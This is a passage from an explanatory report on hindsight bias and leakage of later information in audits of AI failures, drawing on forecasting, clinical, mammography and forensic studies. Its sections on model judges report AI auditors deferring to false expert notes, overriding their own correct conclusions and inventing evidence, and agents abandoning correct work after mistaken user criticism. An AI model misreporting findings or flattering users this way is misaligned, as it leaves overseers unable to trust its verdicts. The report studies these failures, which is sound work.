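| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
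| Average of all eleven | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

Warnings about hindsight barely help people, but a three-sentence warning eliminated the bias in Gemini 3.8 Flash. It did little for Qwen 3.8 Max and nothing for Mistral Large 4. The neutral instruction worked better on average, but it changed two things at once, so we can't tell which helped. Both changes may also have a drawback. Every failure in the experiment was uninformative, and Nakayashiki did not test whether a model that has learned to ignore failures might miss a tool that has really broken.

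Lucky successes did almost no harm. When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note, and the net effect was 0.2 points. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank's failure instruction is worded as if the agent did something wrong, which encourages the writer to recommend a change. After a lucky success, the log still contains evidence against the worse tool. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

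The experiment measures how models apply lessons as well as how they judge past decisions. Nakayashiki prints three lessons that led a model to the worse tool, and all three recommend switching tools after an error within a run, which can be sensible advice. The model that read the lesson then applied it to the first choice of the next run, where it made no sense. In such cases, the mistake may come as much from how the lesson was read as from how it was written. Either way, an organisation that lets agents learn from model-written incident reports would have the same problem.

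### Auditors that can check the facts

The models in these experiments could only read what the researchers gave them. A model auditor with tools can query the database or run the tests itself, which should make it harder to mislead. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models, which judged whether agents had completed their tasks in five collections of agent runs. Each model judged a run three times without a hint and three times with a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite verdict.

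In one run, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge found all 200 rows in the database and scored the run 0.99. When given the false note, the judge again found all 200 rows but deferred to the expert, scored the run 0.70 and failed it. Depending on the model and the collection, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judge had got right without it.

In 67% to 75% of the verdicts that the note overturned, the two Claude models among the judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, investigated, reached the correct conclusion in their own words and then overrode it. The two open-weight models also invented evidence or stopped looking too early. Brown and colleagues got these figures from a "meta-judge" that looked for the cause of each changed verdict by comparing it with the judge's original run, so its input already showed that the verdict had changed.

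The Claude models changed correct verdicts somewhat more often in runs where they took more steps (a correlation of about 0.2). The open-weight models changed them less often. Difficult cases probably take more steps, so the correlation doesn't show that investigating made the Claude models worse.

Notes stating that a fault was present swayed Sonnet 4.6 far more than requests to check for it. Notes also had more effect when they used "definitely" rather than "might", and when they came from a domain expert rather than another model. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. In four of the five collections, false claims of failure harmed the accuracy of verdicts more than false claims of success. The exception was a set of software repairs, many of which came with passing tests.

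A request for an incident review often opens with someone senior confidently stating that the agent got something wrong. Given these results, it is probably better to ask the model auditor whether there was a fault than to tell it there was one. Simple countermeasures in the prompt reduced the damage, but Brown and colleagues found that these countermeasures also made judges ignore notes that would have corrected a wrong verdict.

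This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes or has been told, and it differs from hindsight bias. The note was false, and the judge could have found that out by checking, whereas an auditor of a real failure usually gets a true report of the outcome. Checking the database will confirm that the data is gone, but it won't show whether anyone should have foreseen the loss.

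### Real failures

None of these experiments had a model auditor decide whether a real failure was foreseeable. Brown and colleagues came closest, because their judges examined full records of agents at work, but those judges assessed only whether the task was complete. A direct test would show a model logs of real failures up to the agent's decision and, half of the time, also show what happened next. The model would then say whether the agent should have acted differently. The difference between the two sets of verdicts would be the outcome effect. To compare it with the same effect in people, human reviewers would need to judge the same logs.

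The comparison needs the half that isn't told the outcome, because otherwise ordinary fault-finding could be mistaken for hindsight bias. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a study of AI-written summaries of mental health records, used a model to look for errors in 52 summaries. The model reported 262 errors, but human annotators upheld only 39 of them. There was no bad outcome to bias the model. It agreed fairly well with the annotators on which summaries contained any errors, so its main fault was reporting too many. A model like that would report many errors in an agent's log whether or not the run had ended badly.

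Real records can also contain hindsight, because the people who write them often know how the case ended. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked them to choose a diagnosis from 50 categories. The models were right 25.4% of the time with a reconstruction of what was on record when the patient arrived, 39.7% with summaries that a model had written from the later hospital record, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary.

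Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left the gaps about the same. Other words still pointed to the diagnosis, such as "melena", the term for black stools that suggest bleeding in the gut. The arrival records lack the doctor's notes, so some of the extra information may have been available at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. Still, a model auditor that reads a discharge summary with the diagnosis deleted could easily conclude that the emergency doctor should have known it.

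Removing the outcome from the record may not be enough if the model's training data included it. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues) found that models often use later information even when the prompt sets an explicit cutoff date. A model trained on news from after April 2026 may have learned what happened to PocketOS's database before it reads the log.

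## How can an auditor reconstruct what could have been known at the time?

To judge a mistake by what was knowable, an auditor has to rebuild the information set and keep later information out of it. For the satellite forecast, or any other AI decision, the work has five steps:

1. Fix the decision time. The auditor needs the moment when the system committed itself, because a forecast made on Monday morning could not have used a delay announced that afternoon. An agent that takes forty actions has forty decision times, and the auditor can start with the last one before the harm became irreversible.
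2. Freeze the logs and inputs. This means saving the prompt, the model version, the tool settings and each page as the system received it, because the originals may change. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer show the original figures, which were the only ones that investors could have seen in 1999.
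3. List what the system retrieved, and note what it used. A system that never found the story about the faulty valve has a different problem from one that read the story and ignored it.
4. List what else the system could have obtained, and at what cost. The number of searches is a convenient measure. On one question about Apple's share price, four agents tested by Cao and colleagues ran between 12 and 33 web searches each. A fact that takes two searches to find was within their reach, but one that takes two hundred probably wasn't. Warnings that only the developer held belong on a separate list for the developer.
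5. Exclude everything else. What counts is the date when people could first verify a fact, which may be later than the period the fact describes. In an example from Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, a basketball player's scoring average for the 2018–19 season only became final in April 2019. When a source gives only a year, they assume 31 December, to be safe.

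Zhang and colleagues also sort facts by type. The auditor always removes the outcome and its consequences, always keeps definitions and general background, and only has to look up dates for events, measurements and publications.

### Auditing a forecast step by step

The third and fourth steps are easier if the system recorded how it reached its answer. AuditForecast, the stricter agent that Cao and colleagues built, does this for every forecast. It first calculates a base probability p₀, from a quantitative model if one fits the question, and converts it to odds:

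o₀ = p₀ / (1 − p₀)

Each further piece of evidence gets a likelihood ratio (LR), which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the answer is yes, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is no. A ratio above 1 favours yes. The agent multiplies everything together and converts the result back to a probability:

o = o₀ × LR₁ × LR₂ × …, p = o / (1 + o)

In one example, the agent forecast whether Apple shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. They stood at $296.71 overnight. A model that assumed no trend and typical daily moves of about 1.5% gave a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. The agent then multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak overnight futures, by 0.78 because the shares had passed $300 on four recent days but closed above it only once, and by 1.12 for strong earnings and a share buyback.

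0.308 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 1.12 = 0.229, so p = 0.229 / 1.229 ≈ 18.6%

The shares closed below $300. Another agent had forecast 75% after 33 searches. It discussed Apple's momentum in prose and then gave a number, so an auditor can't tell which judgement made the forecast so high. With AuditForecast, an auditor can check the share price, the volatility and each factor separately.

Multiplying the ratios is only valid if the pieces of evidence are independent given the answer, so the agent merges factors that have the same cause. When Cao and colleagues reran the questions where it had merged factors, this time without merging, the average number of factors rose from 1.12 to 2.62 and the Brier score worsened from 0.088 to 0.104. An auditor who counts missed warnings needs the same check, since five news stories based on one press release are one warning.

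### What the audit of AuditForecast measured

After the questions resolved, Cao and colleagues had a model auditor search the web for what had happened between the forecast and the resolution. The auditor marked the direction of each factor in the agent's forecast as correct, wrong or ambiguous, and judged whether its size was reasonable. It also listed factors the agent had missed and marked whether each was obtainable at the time of the forecast, with "partial" as a middle option. An audit of foreseeability needs this last mark so that surprises that came after the forecast don't count against the agent.

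When GPT-5.4 was the agent answering questions about share prices, the auditor judged 73% of the directions correct and 66% of the sizes reasonable. The agent had captured 74% of the factors it could have obtained.

The marks for direction are less useful than they look. The auditor knew how each question had resolved and was told to mark a direction correct if it matched the factor's effect as seen afterwards. Because it had only one course of events to go on, it is likely to mark a factor wrong when events went the other way. But suppose the odds are even and a perfectly judged factor has a ratio of 2. The odds become two to one, so the opposite result will still follow a third of the time. If results alone decided the marks, a flawless agent would score 67% with only such factors, and 54% with factors as weak as the 0.85 for overnight futures.

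Marking factors by results can also make a worthless one look good. The Apple question started at a 23.6% probability of "yes", so a factor that pointed to "no" for no good reason would still have about a 76% chance of looking right. A score of 73% could therefore come from either good or poor judgement.

Brier scores are better evidence that the factors helped, because they don't depend on an auditor's opinion. Adding the factors improved the average score for all three models Cao and colleagues tested, on all three sources of questions, although most of the accuracy came from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the score improved from 0.0980 with the base probability alone to 0.0938 with the factors.

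The 74% has a different weakness. The auditor found missed factors by looking at what had moved prices, so its list would leave out any factor that seemed just as important beforehand but did not move them. For forecasts that resolved on 22 April 2026, news about a ceasefire with Iran turned out to be a main driver of a market rally. The agent included the ceasefire as a factor in only about half of those forecasts, although its search summaries often mentioned it. The news was clearly available, but we can't tell from that how much it stood out from everything else the agent had read.

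### Why an available fact can be hard to pick out

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured how much easier it is to choose the useful facts when all of them are visible. The main test used 181 medical cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from the complete record. In the foresight condition, the model received only the patient's initial description and requested further evidence one item at a time. In the hindsight condition, the same model received the completed case without the correct diagnosis and ranked the facts by usefulness. A fresh session then made a diagnosis from the initial description and the facts chosen in one of the two conditions.

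| Number of requests or chosen facts | Correct with evidence requested in foresight | Correct with evidence chosen in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |
| 12 | 52.5% | 77.3% |

Some requests produced nothing new, so three requests yielded 2.09 new facts on average. This explains a small part of the gap. When Ling limited the hindsight condition to the same number of facts, that condition still led by 63.0% to 33.1%. The main difference was which facts the model had. In 64.6% of cases, six requests did not produce the fact that the model ranked first in hindsight.

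To test whether the model had failed to generate the right question, Ling gave it a menu of possible requests with the results hidden. On 120 cases, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% both with and without the menu, compared with 75.0% in hindsight.

The model had enough medical knowledge to use the evidence, and the menu listed what it could request, but it didn't have the results in advance. The abnormal scan is easy to spot in a completed record, but beforehand it was one of many scans that might have come back normal. An auditor who picks out the decisive test after reading the whole record has the same advantage as the model in the hindsight condition, even without being told the diagnosis.

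Ling says that the gap between hindsight and foresight doesn't show that all of the missed evidence was avoidable. Some of it probably was. About a quarter of the requests (25.3%) returned a fact the model already had, which can be recognized as a waste without hindsight. On 200 cases from another benchmark, a better method of asking questions raised accuracy by 14.5 percentage points over the standard method. The better method didn't see the results in advance, so its gain is fairer evidence of avoidable error than the gap is.

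For a single failure, an auditor can list everything that looked worth checking when the system made its decision and ask where the decisive fact would have ranked. If the valve story was one of three articles about the launch, the system should have read it. The case against the system is much weaker if the story was one of three hundred and most of the others also reported some minor fault.

### Records written after the outcome

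The records an auditor works from may already contain hindsight. In the emergency cases studied by Zhu and colleagues, models did better with texts written later than with a reconstruction of the arrival record. The difference was 14.2 percentage points for benchmark summaries and 19.8 for discharge histories.

Zhu and colleagues applied the exclusion step in their method, HindAudit. They kept the patient's sex and the triage record, which gives the main complaint, vital signs, pain score and urgency. From the discharge summary, they kept only the sections on the patient's history before admission, such as allergies and past illnesses. They left out the account of the current illness and the list of procedures.

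Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark summaries were easier simply because they read as a story. They had a model rewrite the arrival records in the same style, which raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. They then fixed their analysis in advance and repeated it on 1,091 other patients. Accuracy was 11.1 points higher with the summaries than with the arrival records, and 18.1 points higher with the discharge histories. Both gaps were slightly smaller than in the first group.

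Removing the names of diagnoses made almost no difference to the gap. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the names with a placeholder, a simple text classifier got better at guessing the diagnosis from the summaries, going from 49.1% to 52.5%, because the placeholder was itself a clue. Deleting the words avoided this problem. An auditor who blacks out a few lines of an agent's log may likewise reveal where the trouble started.

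The gap is only an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the reconstruction leaves out some of what the emergency doctor knew. The doctor would have asked when the pain began and what had changed since, and some of the answers appear only in the discharge summary. An auditor can't separate those answers from hindsight without notes from the day itself.

An AI agent's logs can record each input as it arrives, which makes it easier to reconstruct what the agent could have known. Whoever writes an incident report already knows the outcome and chooses the details that explain it. An auditor who has both should use the logs to reconstruct the decision.

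### Later information from search engines

Temporal leakage occurs when later information enters a reconstruction of what was known earlier. It can easily happen when an auditor searches the web for what was publicly available at the time, even with a filter meant to show only older pages.

Paleka and colleagues describe several ways date filters fail. Publishers update pages without changing the date, sidebars and comments show recent news, and search engines often have no record of when a page first appeared. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result, dated 14 January, featured the prize.

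A search engine's ranking can also reflect later events, even if every page it returns is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. Later events plausibly caused that ranking, though they can't prove it. If a faulty valve delayed the satellite, a search today may put the valve story at the top. The auditor would then conclude that one search would have found the story, when at the time it may have been on the fifth page of results.

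The most reliable remedy is an archive of pages saved at the time. Simple keyword matching also avoids the ranking problem, because it uses no information about later events, though it finds less. Filtering out pages that mention later events is easier, but it can make the past look clearer than it was. Such a page may have contained evidence that pointed the wrong way before it was updated, and the auditor loses that evidence by dropping the page.

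Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tried to measure how much leakage remains. Their forecasting system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, searches the news for evidence, and they tested it on questions whose answers were already known. They had a language model flag search results that revealed later information, then checked 502 of its decisions by hand. The model had caught 16 of the 25 real leaks in the sample and wrongly flagged 65 clean results. Alur and colleagues trust the results that the model didn't flag, and only 9 of those 421 contained leaks. But that share is low mainly because leaks were rare in the sample, as the model missed more than a third of them.

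An estimated 1.65% of all search results leaked, which barely changed the system's average score. Its Brier score was 0.1159 with everything included, 0.1161 without the flagged responses, and 0.1166 assuming a forecast of 50% on every question with five or more flags. The system also forecast markets that were still open, where leakage is impossible. On the 64 that closed within days, it scored 0.1002 and the market scored 0.1111, although 64 questions are too few to show which was better.

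A low rate of leakage is less reassuring when an auditor is investigating one failure. If each result independently has a 1.65% chance of leaking, an auditor who reads 50 results has a 56% chance of seeing at least one leak (1 − 0.9835⁵⁰). One leaked page can determine the verdict, even if it would barely change an average over hundreds of questions. The auditor also can't use open questions as a check, because the failure has already happened.

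### Later information from a model's training

An AI model used as an auditor can let later information into its judgment even without searching for anything, because its training data may include the outcome. The ExAnte benchmark, by Liu and colleagues, measures this leakage with four tasks in which a model has to answer as if from an earlier date: predicting share prices, dating unexpected events, stating facts about a topic, and listing notable research papers.

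In the share-price task, the prompt tells a model to treat the date as a year earlier and predict a company's share price. Liu and colleagues first check that the model gives the real price when asked directly, since otherwise there is nothing to leak. They count a prediction as a leak if it differs from the real price by less than 3% of the share's price on the assumed date. GPT-4o leaked in 86.6% of cases when the prompt only stated the date, and in 7.2% when the prompt also forbade the use of later information. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same instruction reduced leakage from 86.6% to 43.9%.

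Those models date from 2024. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, tested newer ones, since superseded, on the task of dating unexpected events. They also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respect a cutoff. The table shows how often each model gave away an event that happened after its cutoff date:

| Model | Cutoff 1 day before the event | 14 days before | 30 days before |
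|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 80.8% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaked far more when the cutoff was close to the event. This is a problem for audits, because the decision often comes only minutes or days before the outcome. Ding and colleagues found less leakage when the prompt gave a direct rule ("Use only information available before…") than when it asked the model to pretend ("Assume today is…"), and less when the rule came before the question than after it.

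Ding and colleagues had a stronger model write critiques of sample answers, judging whether each answer used information from after the cutoff and explaining why. They then trained the small model to write such critiques, after which it leaked much less in its own answers.

Leakage fell less, from 21.8% to 14.0%, when the model had to write several facts about a topic. An audit is more like this task, because a verdict may depend on many facts. Both tests also count a later fact only if the model states it. A model auditor that knows how the PocketOS incident ended could judge the agent more harshly without mentioning anything that happened after the decision.

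A simpler remedy is to use a model released before the outcome. Paleka and colleagues recommend relying on the release date because reported training cutoffs are only approximate. One version of GPT-4o had a reported cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. The answer may have been a guess, because the press had already discussed a possible visit. Even an old model can reveal later events if its developer has since added recent news to its system prompt.

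The model that made the mistake was in use before the outcome, so its training can't have included the result. If the developer still offers the same version, an auditor can give it the frozen inputs and ask what else it would check, though it may miss the same things again.

An AI auditor can also infer the outcome from the request for an audit. Paleka and colleagues give a similar example from forecasting tests. Suppose a tester in 2025 asks a model to predict, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. If the model has information that the test is taking place in 2025 and that the answer is already settled, it can infer that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Few people order a review of a satellite launch that went to plan, so a request for one suggests that something went wrong. Requesting reviews of successful launches as well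 would make each request less revealing.

If only a newer model is available, the auditor can check its reasoning one claim at a time. Zhang and colleagues built a system, TimeSPEC, that splits a model's explanation into separate claims and looks up when each became verifiable. If any claim is too late, the system writes a new answer and checks that too, and it bases the final prediction only on claims that passed. They also measure how much each claim matters, using its Shapley value φ. This is the average change in the prediction when the claim joins a set of the others, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. The share of the reasoning that depends on leaked information is then

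Σ |φᵢ| × ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i leaked and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a verdict rests on four claims with influences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first leaked. A quarter of the claims leaked, but they account for half of the reasoning.

On 350 predictions about Supreme Court rulings, basketball salaries and share returns, TimeSPEC reduced this measure by 75% to 99% compared with ordinary prompting. It uses web searches to date the claims, so it can have the same faults as date filters. An auditor can do the same by hand with a finished verdict, by removing every claim that depends on later information and checking whether the rest still support the conclusion.

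## Does hiding the outcome from auditors give fairer verdicts?

Reviewers in a blinded audit judge a decision without knowing how it turned out, so they have no outcome to set aside. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors knew the outcome, and they scored the same diagnostic decisions about one point out of ten lower when the patient did badly.

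An organisation can hide the outcome more or less thoroughly. From weakest to strongest, the main designs are:

1. Informed review. Reviewers see only failures and know what went wrong.
2. Blinded review. Reviewers see the record up to the decision, and nobody tells them how it ended. If every case they get is a failure, they will soon guess.
3. Mixed blinded review. Someone shuffles the failures with control cases, which are similar outputs that turned out well, so that selection for review no longer gives the result away.
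4. Two-stage review. Reviewers judge a mixed set blind and put their verdicts in writing. Only then do they learn the outcomes, and any change they make goes on record beside the first verdict, with a reason.

### Second readings of old mammograms

The best comparisons of these designs come from breast screening. Some women get a clear result and then develop symptoms of cancer before their next appointment. Radiologists call these interval cancers, and they reread the earlier mammogram to find out whether the screeners missed something. Often the screeners missed nothing, because the tumour was invisible at the time or has grown since.

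In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists in Norway reviewed mammograms from 231 women with interval cancers in several ways. In the blinded readings, these mammograms were mixed with those of 373 healthy women and 117 women whose cancer the screeners had caught. In the informed readings, the radiologists knew about the cancer.

McCann (1999), in *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm*, describes a similar test by Moberg and colleagues. Reviewers read the films of 59 interval cancers twice, once mixed with 416 other films and once without them. Some reviewers marked the wrong breast even in the unmixed set, so they evidently knew that each woman had cancer but not where.

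Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, had three radiologists review old films without knowing it. They changed the identifiers on the films and slipped them into the radiologists' daily work, never more than one at a time. They compared the results with their centre's usual blinded review, in which radiologists read films of 17 to 20 interval cancers mixed with 80 normal films and know that it is a special exercise.

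| Review | Interval cancers | Called missed by readers who knew more | Called missed by readers who knew less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, individual readings | 231 | 35.9% | 19.9% |
| Stockholm, three reviewers | 59 | 25% to 27% | 12% to 15% |
| Gordon and colleagues | 21 | 29% | 14% |

In each comparison, the extra knowledge roughly doubled the share of cancers that readers called missed. The difference in the last row is three films, which could easily be due to chance.

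Some of the doubling is reasonable. A radiologist who knows that about one film in five shows a cancer should be more suspicious than one reading ordinary screening films, where cancer is rare. But the original screener was reading ordinary films and should be judged by the level of suspicion those films warranted. Similarly, if half the runs in an AI audit are failures, reviewers will be more suspicious than anyone watching the live system had reason to be. Including many more control cases than failures brings the audit closer to real conditions.

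Seeing the later film makes a larger difference. In *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast-Carcinoma*, Harvey and colleagues (1993) had radiologists review earlier films from 73 patients. Blinded readers saw signs of cancer in 30 patients (41%). Readers with the later mammogram beside them saw signs in 25 more, bringing the total to 75%. Most of the additional signs were areas where one breast looked denser than the other. Harvey and colleagues conclude that missing such a sign isn't necessarily negligent.

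Radiologists have a separate category for cancers that are visible in retrospect but too subtle to count as missed. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* calls these "minimal signs". An audit of an AI agent could use a similar middle verdict for a warning that was in the log but didn't stand out.

Reviewers' belief that they would have caught an error is poor evidence that they would have. Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammographic interval cancer review*, looked at 85 instances in which a reader had passed a film at screening and later reread it in a review. In 53 of them, the reader now said that the woman should have been called back, despite having passed the same film before. The sample included only cancers that the review had judged visible, so it overstates how often readers change their minds.

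The threshold for calling something a mistake can matter more than blinding. In the Norwegian study, 16.8% of the cancers counted as missed if at least four radiologists rated the film "probably benign" or worse. Only 1.3% did if the rating had to be "probably malignant" or worse. Auditors should therefore set the threshold before anyone reads a case, because whoever sets it afterwards can pick the one that gives the result they want.

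### How far reviewers agree

Hiding the outcome removes an error that reviewers share, but it doesn't make them agree. Hayward and Hofer (2001) had physicians review 111 deaths in seven American veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated about 6% of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. But when one reviewer blamed a death on an error, most others who read the same file usually disagreed.

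Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, reanalysed those 111 deaths along with 191 from Britain. They estimated the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. It was 0.23 in the American data and 0.27 in the British. The rest came from differences between reviewers and from inconsistency.

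Averaging several independent reviews helps. If one review has reliability r, the average of n reviews has reliability

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If a single reviewer's reliability (r) is 0.25, averaging the ratings of two reviewers raises it to only 0.4. It takes twelve reviewers to reach 0.8, the standard Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for deciding about a single death.

Disagreement between reviewers also inflates the number of deaths that look preventable. In the British data, 9% of individual reviews called the death probably or definitely preventable. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues statistically removed the noise, the figure was below 1% of deaths. Most deaths are well below the threshold for "probably preventable", so random variation in ratings moves many more deaths above it than below it.

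Even so, two audits may agree on how many failures were preventable without agreeing on which ones. A commentary from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001), suggests that Hayward and Hofer's reviewers may have wanted to show that hospitals were safer than people said. It also notes that their 6% rate is close to the 8% in an earlier study.

All of these reviewers knew that the patient had died. Twelve of them would give a more consistent answer than one, but if knowing about the death biased them all, their answer would still be biased. An audit needs several reviewers to reduce noise, and it needs to hide the outcome from them to reduce the bias they share.

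### Writing the verdict down first

Forensic scientists have a procedure that preserves an examiner's initial judgement before the examiner sees potentially biasing information. They adopted it because context sways them too. In an early experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

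The procedure is called linear sequential unmasking. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, the examiner first studies the print from the crime scene alone and records its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. The examiner may later change only certain parts of the first analysis and must document each change. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory moved toward this order partly because of the Mayfield case, in which its examiners wrongly matched an American lawyer's fingerprint to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Investigators found that the examiners had reasoned backwards from his print to the Madrid print.

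An expanded version also ranks the remaining information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, examiners start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Auditors reviewing a failed AI agent would therefore start with the inputs and logs up to the decision, then read the agent's own explanation, then the customer's complaint, and finally the outcome.

Some cancer reviews already work in two stages. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists first read 110 negative screening examinations of women who were later found to have cancer. The 53 cases in which all five gave both breasts the lowest score counted as true negatives. The radiologists then discussed only the remaining 57, using the later images and tissue results. Hindsight could still affect the verdicts on those 57, but the other 53 could not be reclassified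 as missed cancers.

Blinding can also hide who is paying. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* describes a procedure in which an intermediary sends an expert witness the case file without naming the client, and the expert writes an opinion before learning which side asked for it. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) tested how such experts affect verdicts, using 275 mock jurors who watched a staged medical malpractice trial. Without a blinded expert, 46% of jurors found negligence. A blinded expert who supported the plaintiff doubled the odds of that verdict, which would raise 46% to about 63%. One who supported the defendant halved the odds, which would lower it to about 30%.

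Robertson and Yokum measured how persuasive blinded experts were, not how often they were right. This kind of blinding doesn't reduce hindsight bias, because the expert still knows what happened to the patient. In AI audits, it would help with bias toward whoever is paying, since a developer usually pays for the review of its own system. However, a lawyer who dislikes the blinded opinion can quietly drop it and hire an ordinary expert, and a company could do the same with an audit unless the contract requires it to publish every report.

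### AI agents that commit before criticism

AI agents often abandon correct work when a user complains about it. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tests whether writing things down first helps. Before reading the user's reply, the agent privately records its main claims, the check behind each one, and its confidence in each from 0 to 1. If its confidence in a claim is at least 0.5 and the complaint is vague, the rule is to keep the work and ask which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent runs a check and changes the work only if the check finds an error.

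One test used five Gemini models and 20 draft reports and calculations. Fifteen drafts were correct, but a simulated user mistakenly criticised them. The other five had real flaws, which the user pointed out.

| Method | Correct drafts spoiled after mistaken criticism | Flawed drafts fixed after valid criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 (54.7%) | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after reading the criticism | 34 of 75 (45.3%) | 24 of 25 |
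| Record written before reading it | 9 of 75 (12.0%) | 23 of 25 |

The second and third methods used the same kind of record and the same rule, so the timing made the difference. Bui's explanation is that an agent which has already read the objection writes a record that agrees with it.

Agents reviewing code needed both the earlier record and the rule. With the record alone, they still treated any objection as an order to change their answer. A two-stage audit likewise needs a rule about what can change a written verdict. The rule could require the reviewer to name a fact that was missing from the first stage and that people could have known when the system acted.

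These results apply only partly to audits. The agents were defending their own work, while an auditor judges someone else's. The criticism that misled them was also false, whereas most reports of an outcome are true. Bui tested only Gemini models, mostly with brief, vague complaints. Committing early can also preserve a mistake. On some financial questions, smaller models began with a wrong calculation and did worse when they stuck to it after a helpful hint. An auditor who commits to a verdict before reading the whole log runs the same risk.

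### A copy that never saw the context

When a model has seen an outcome, a developer can start a fresh copy that hasn't, which isn't possible with a person. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tried this with information about race and gender. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without those details. They measured how much the details changed each model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of answering "yes".

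| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Given a redacted version in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |
| Asked what it would decide if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

A shift of 3.85 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%. The instructions reduced the models' average preference for particular groups but moved individual answers further from the blinded ones. Redacting the case within the same conversation also failed by this measure, because the model had already read the original.

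Compared with giving no special instruction, the shifts shrank only when the model received an answer from a fresh copy of itself that had seen just the redacted case. Both models usually adopted that answer.

The models didn't always follow the blinded copy's verdict. In a second test, they judged 60 disputes in which the user was one of the parties, while the copy saw only labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that the models sometimes knowingly favoured the user. An audit should record the blinded copy's verdict unchanged, so that a model that knows the outcome can't overrule it unnoticed.

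Both models are old, and some current ones have done much better at ignoring a single sentence about the outcome. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on that ability, but it does depend on good redaction. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either in the cases it wrote for its copy, but it left gendered pronouns in a third of them. An outcome is harder to remove from an incident file, and a fresh copy may have learned in training how a famous incident ended.

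### What each difference measures

Suppose that a company audits 500 failures of a customer-service agent and 500 control cases. Informed reviewers call 60% of the failures avoidable. Blinded reviewers find a serious flaw in 35% of the failures and 25% of the control cases. (The numbers are invented.)

The 25-point difference between 60% and 35% is the outcome effect. It includes hindsight bias, outcome bias and any fair inference from the result. It may also include an effect of wording, because "avoidable" and "seriously flawed" mean different things. The company should ask both groups the same question.

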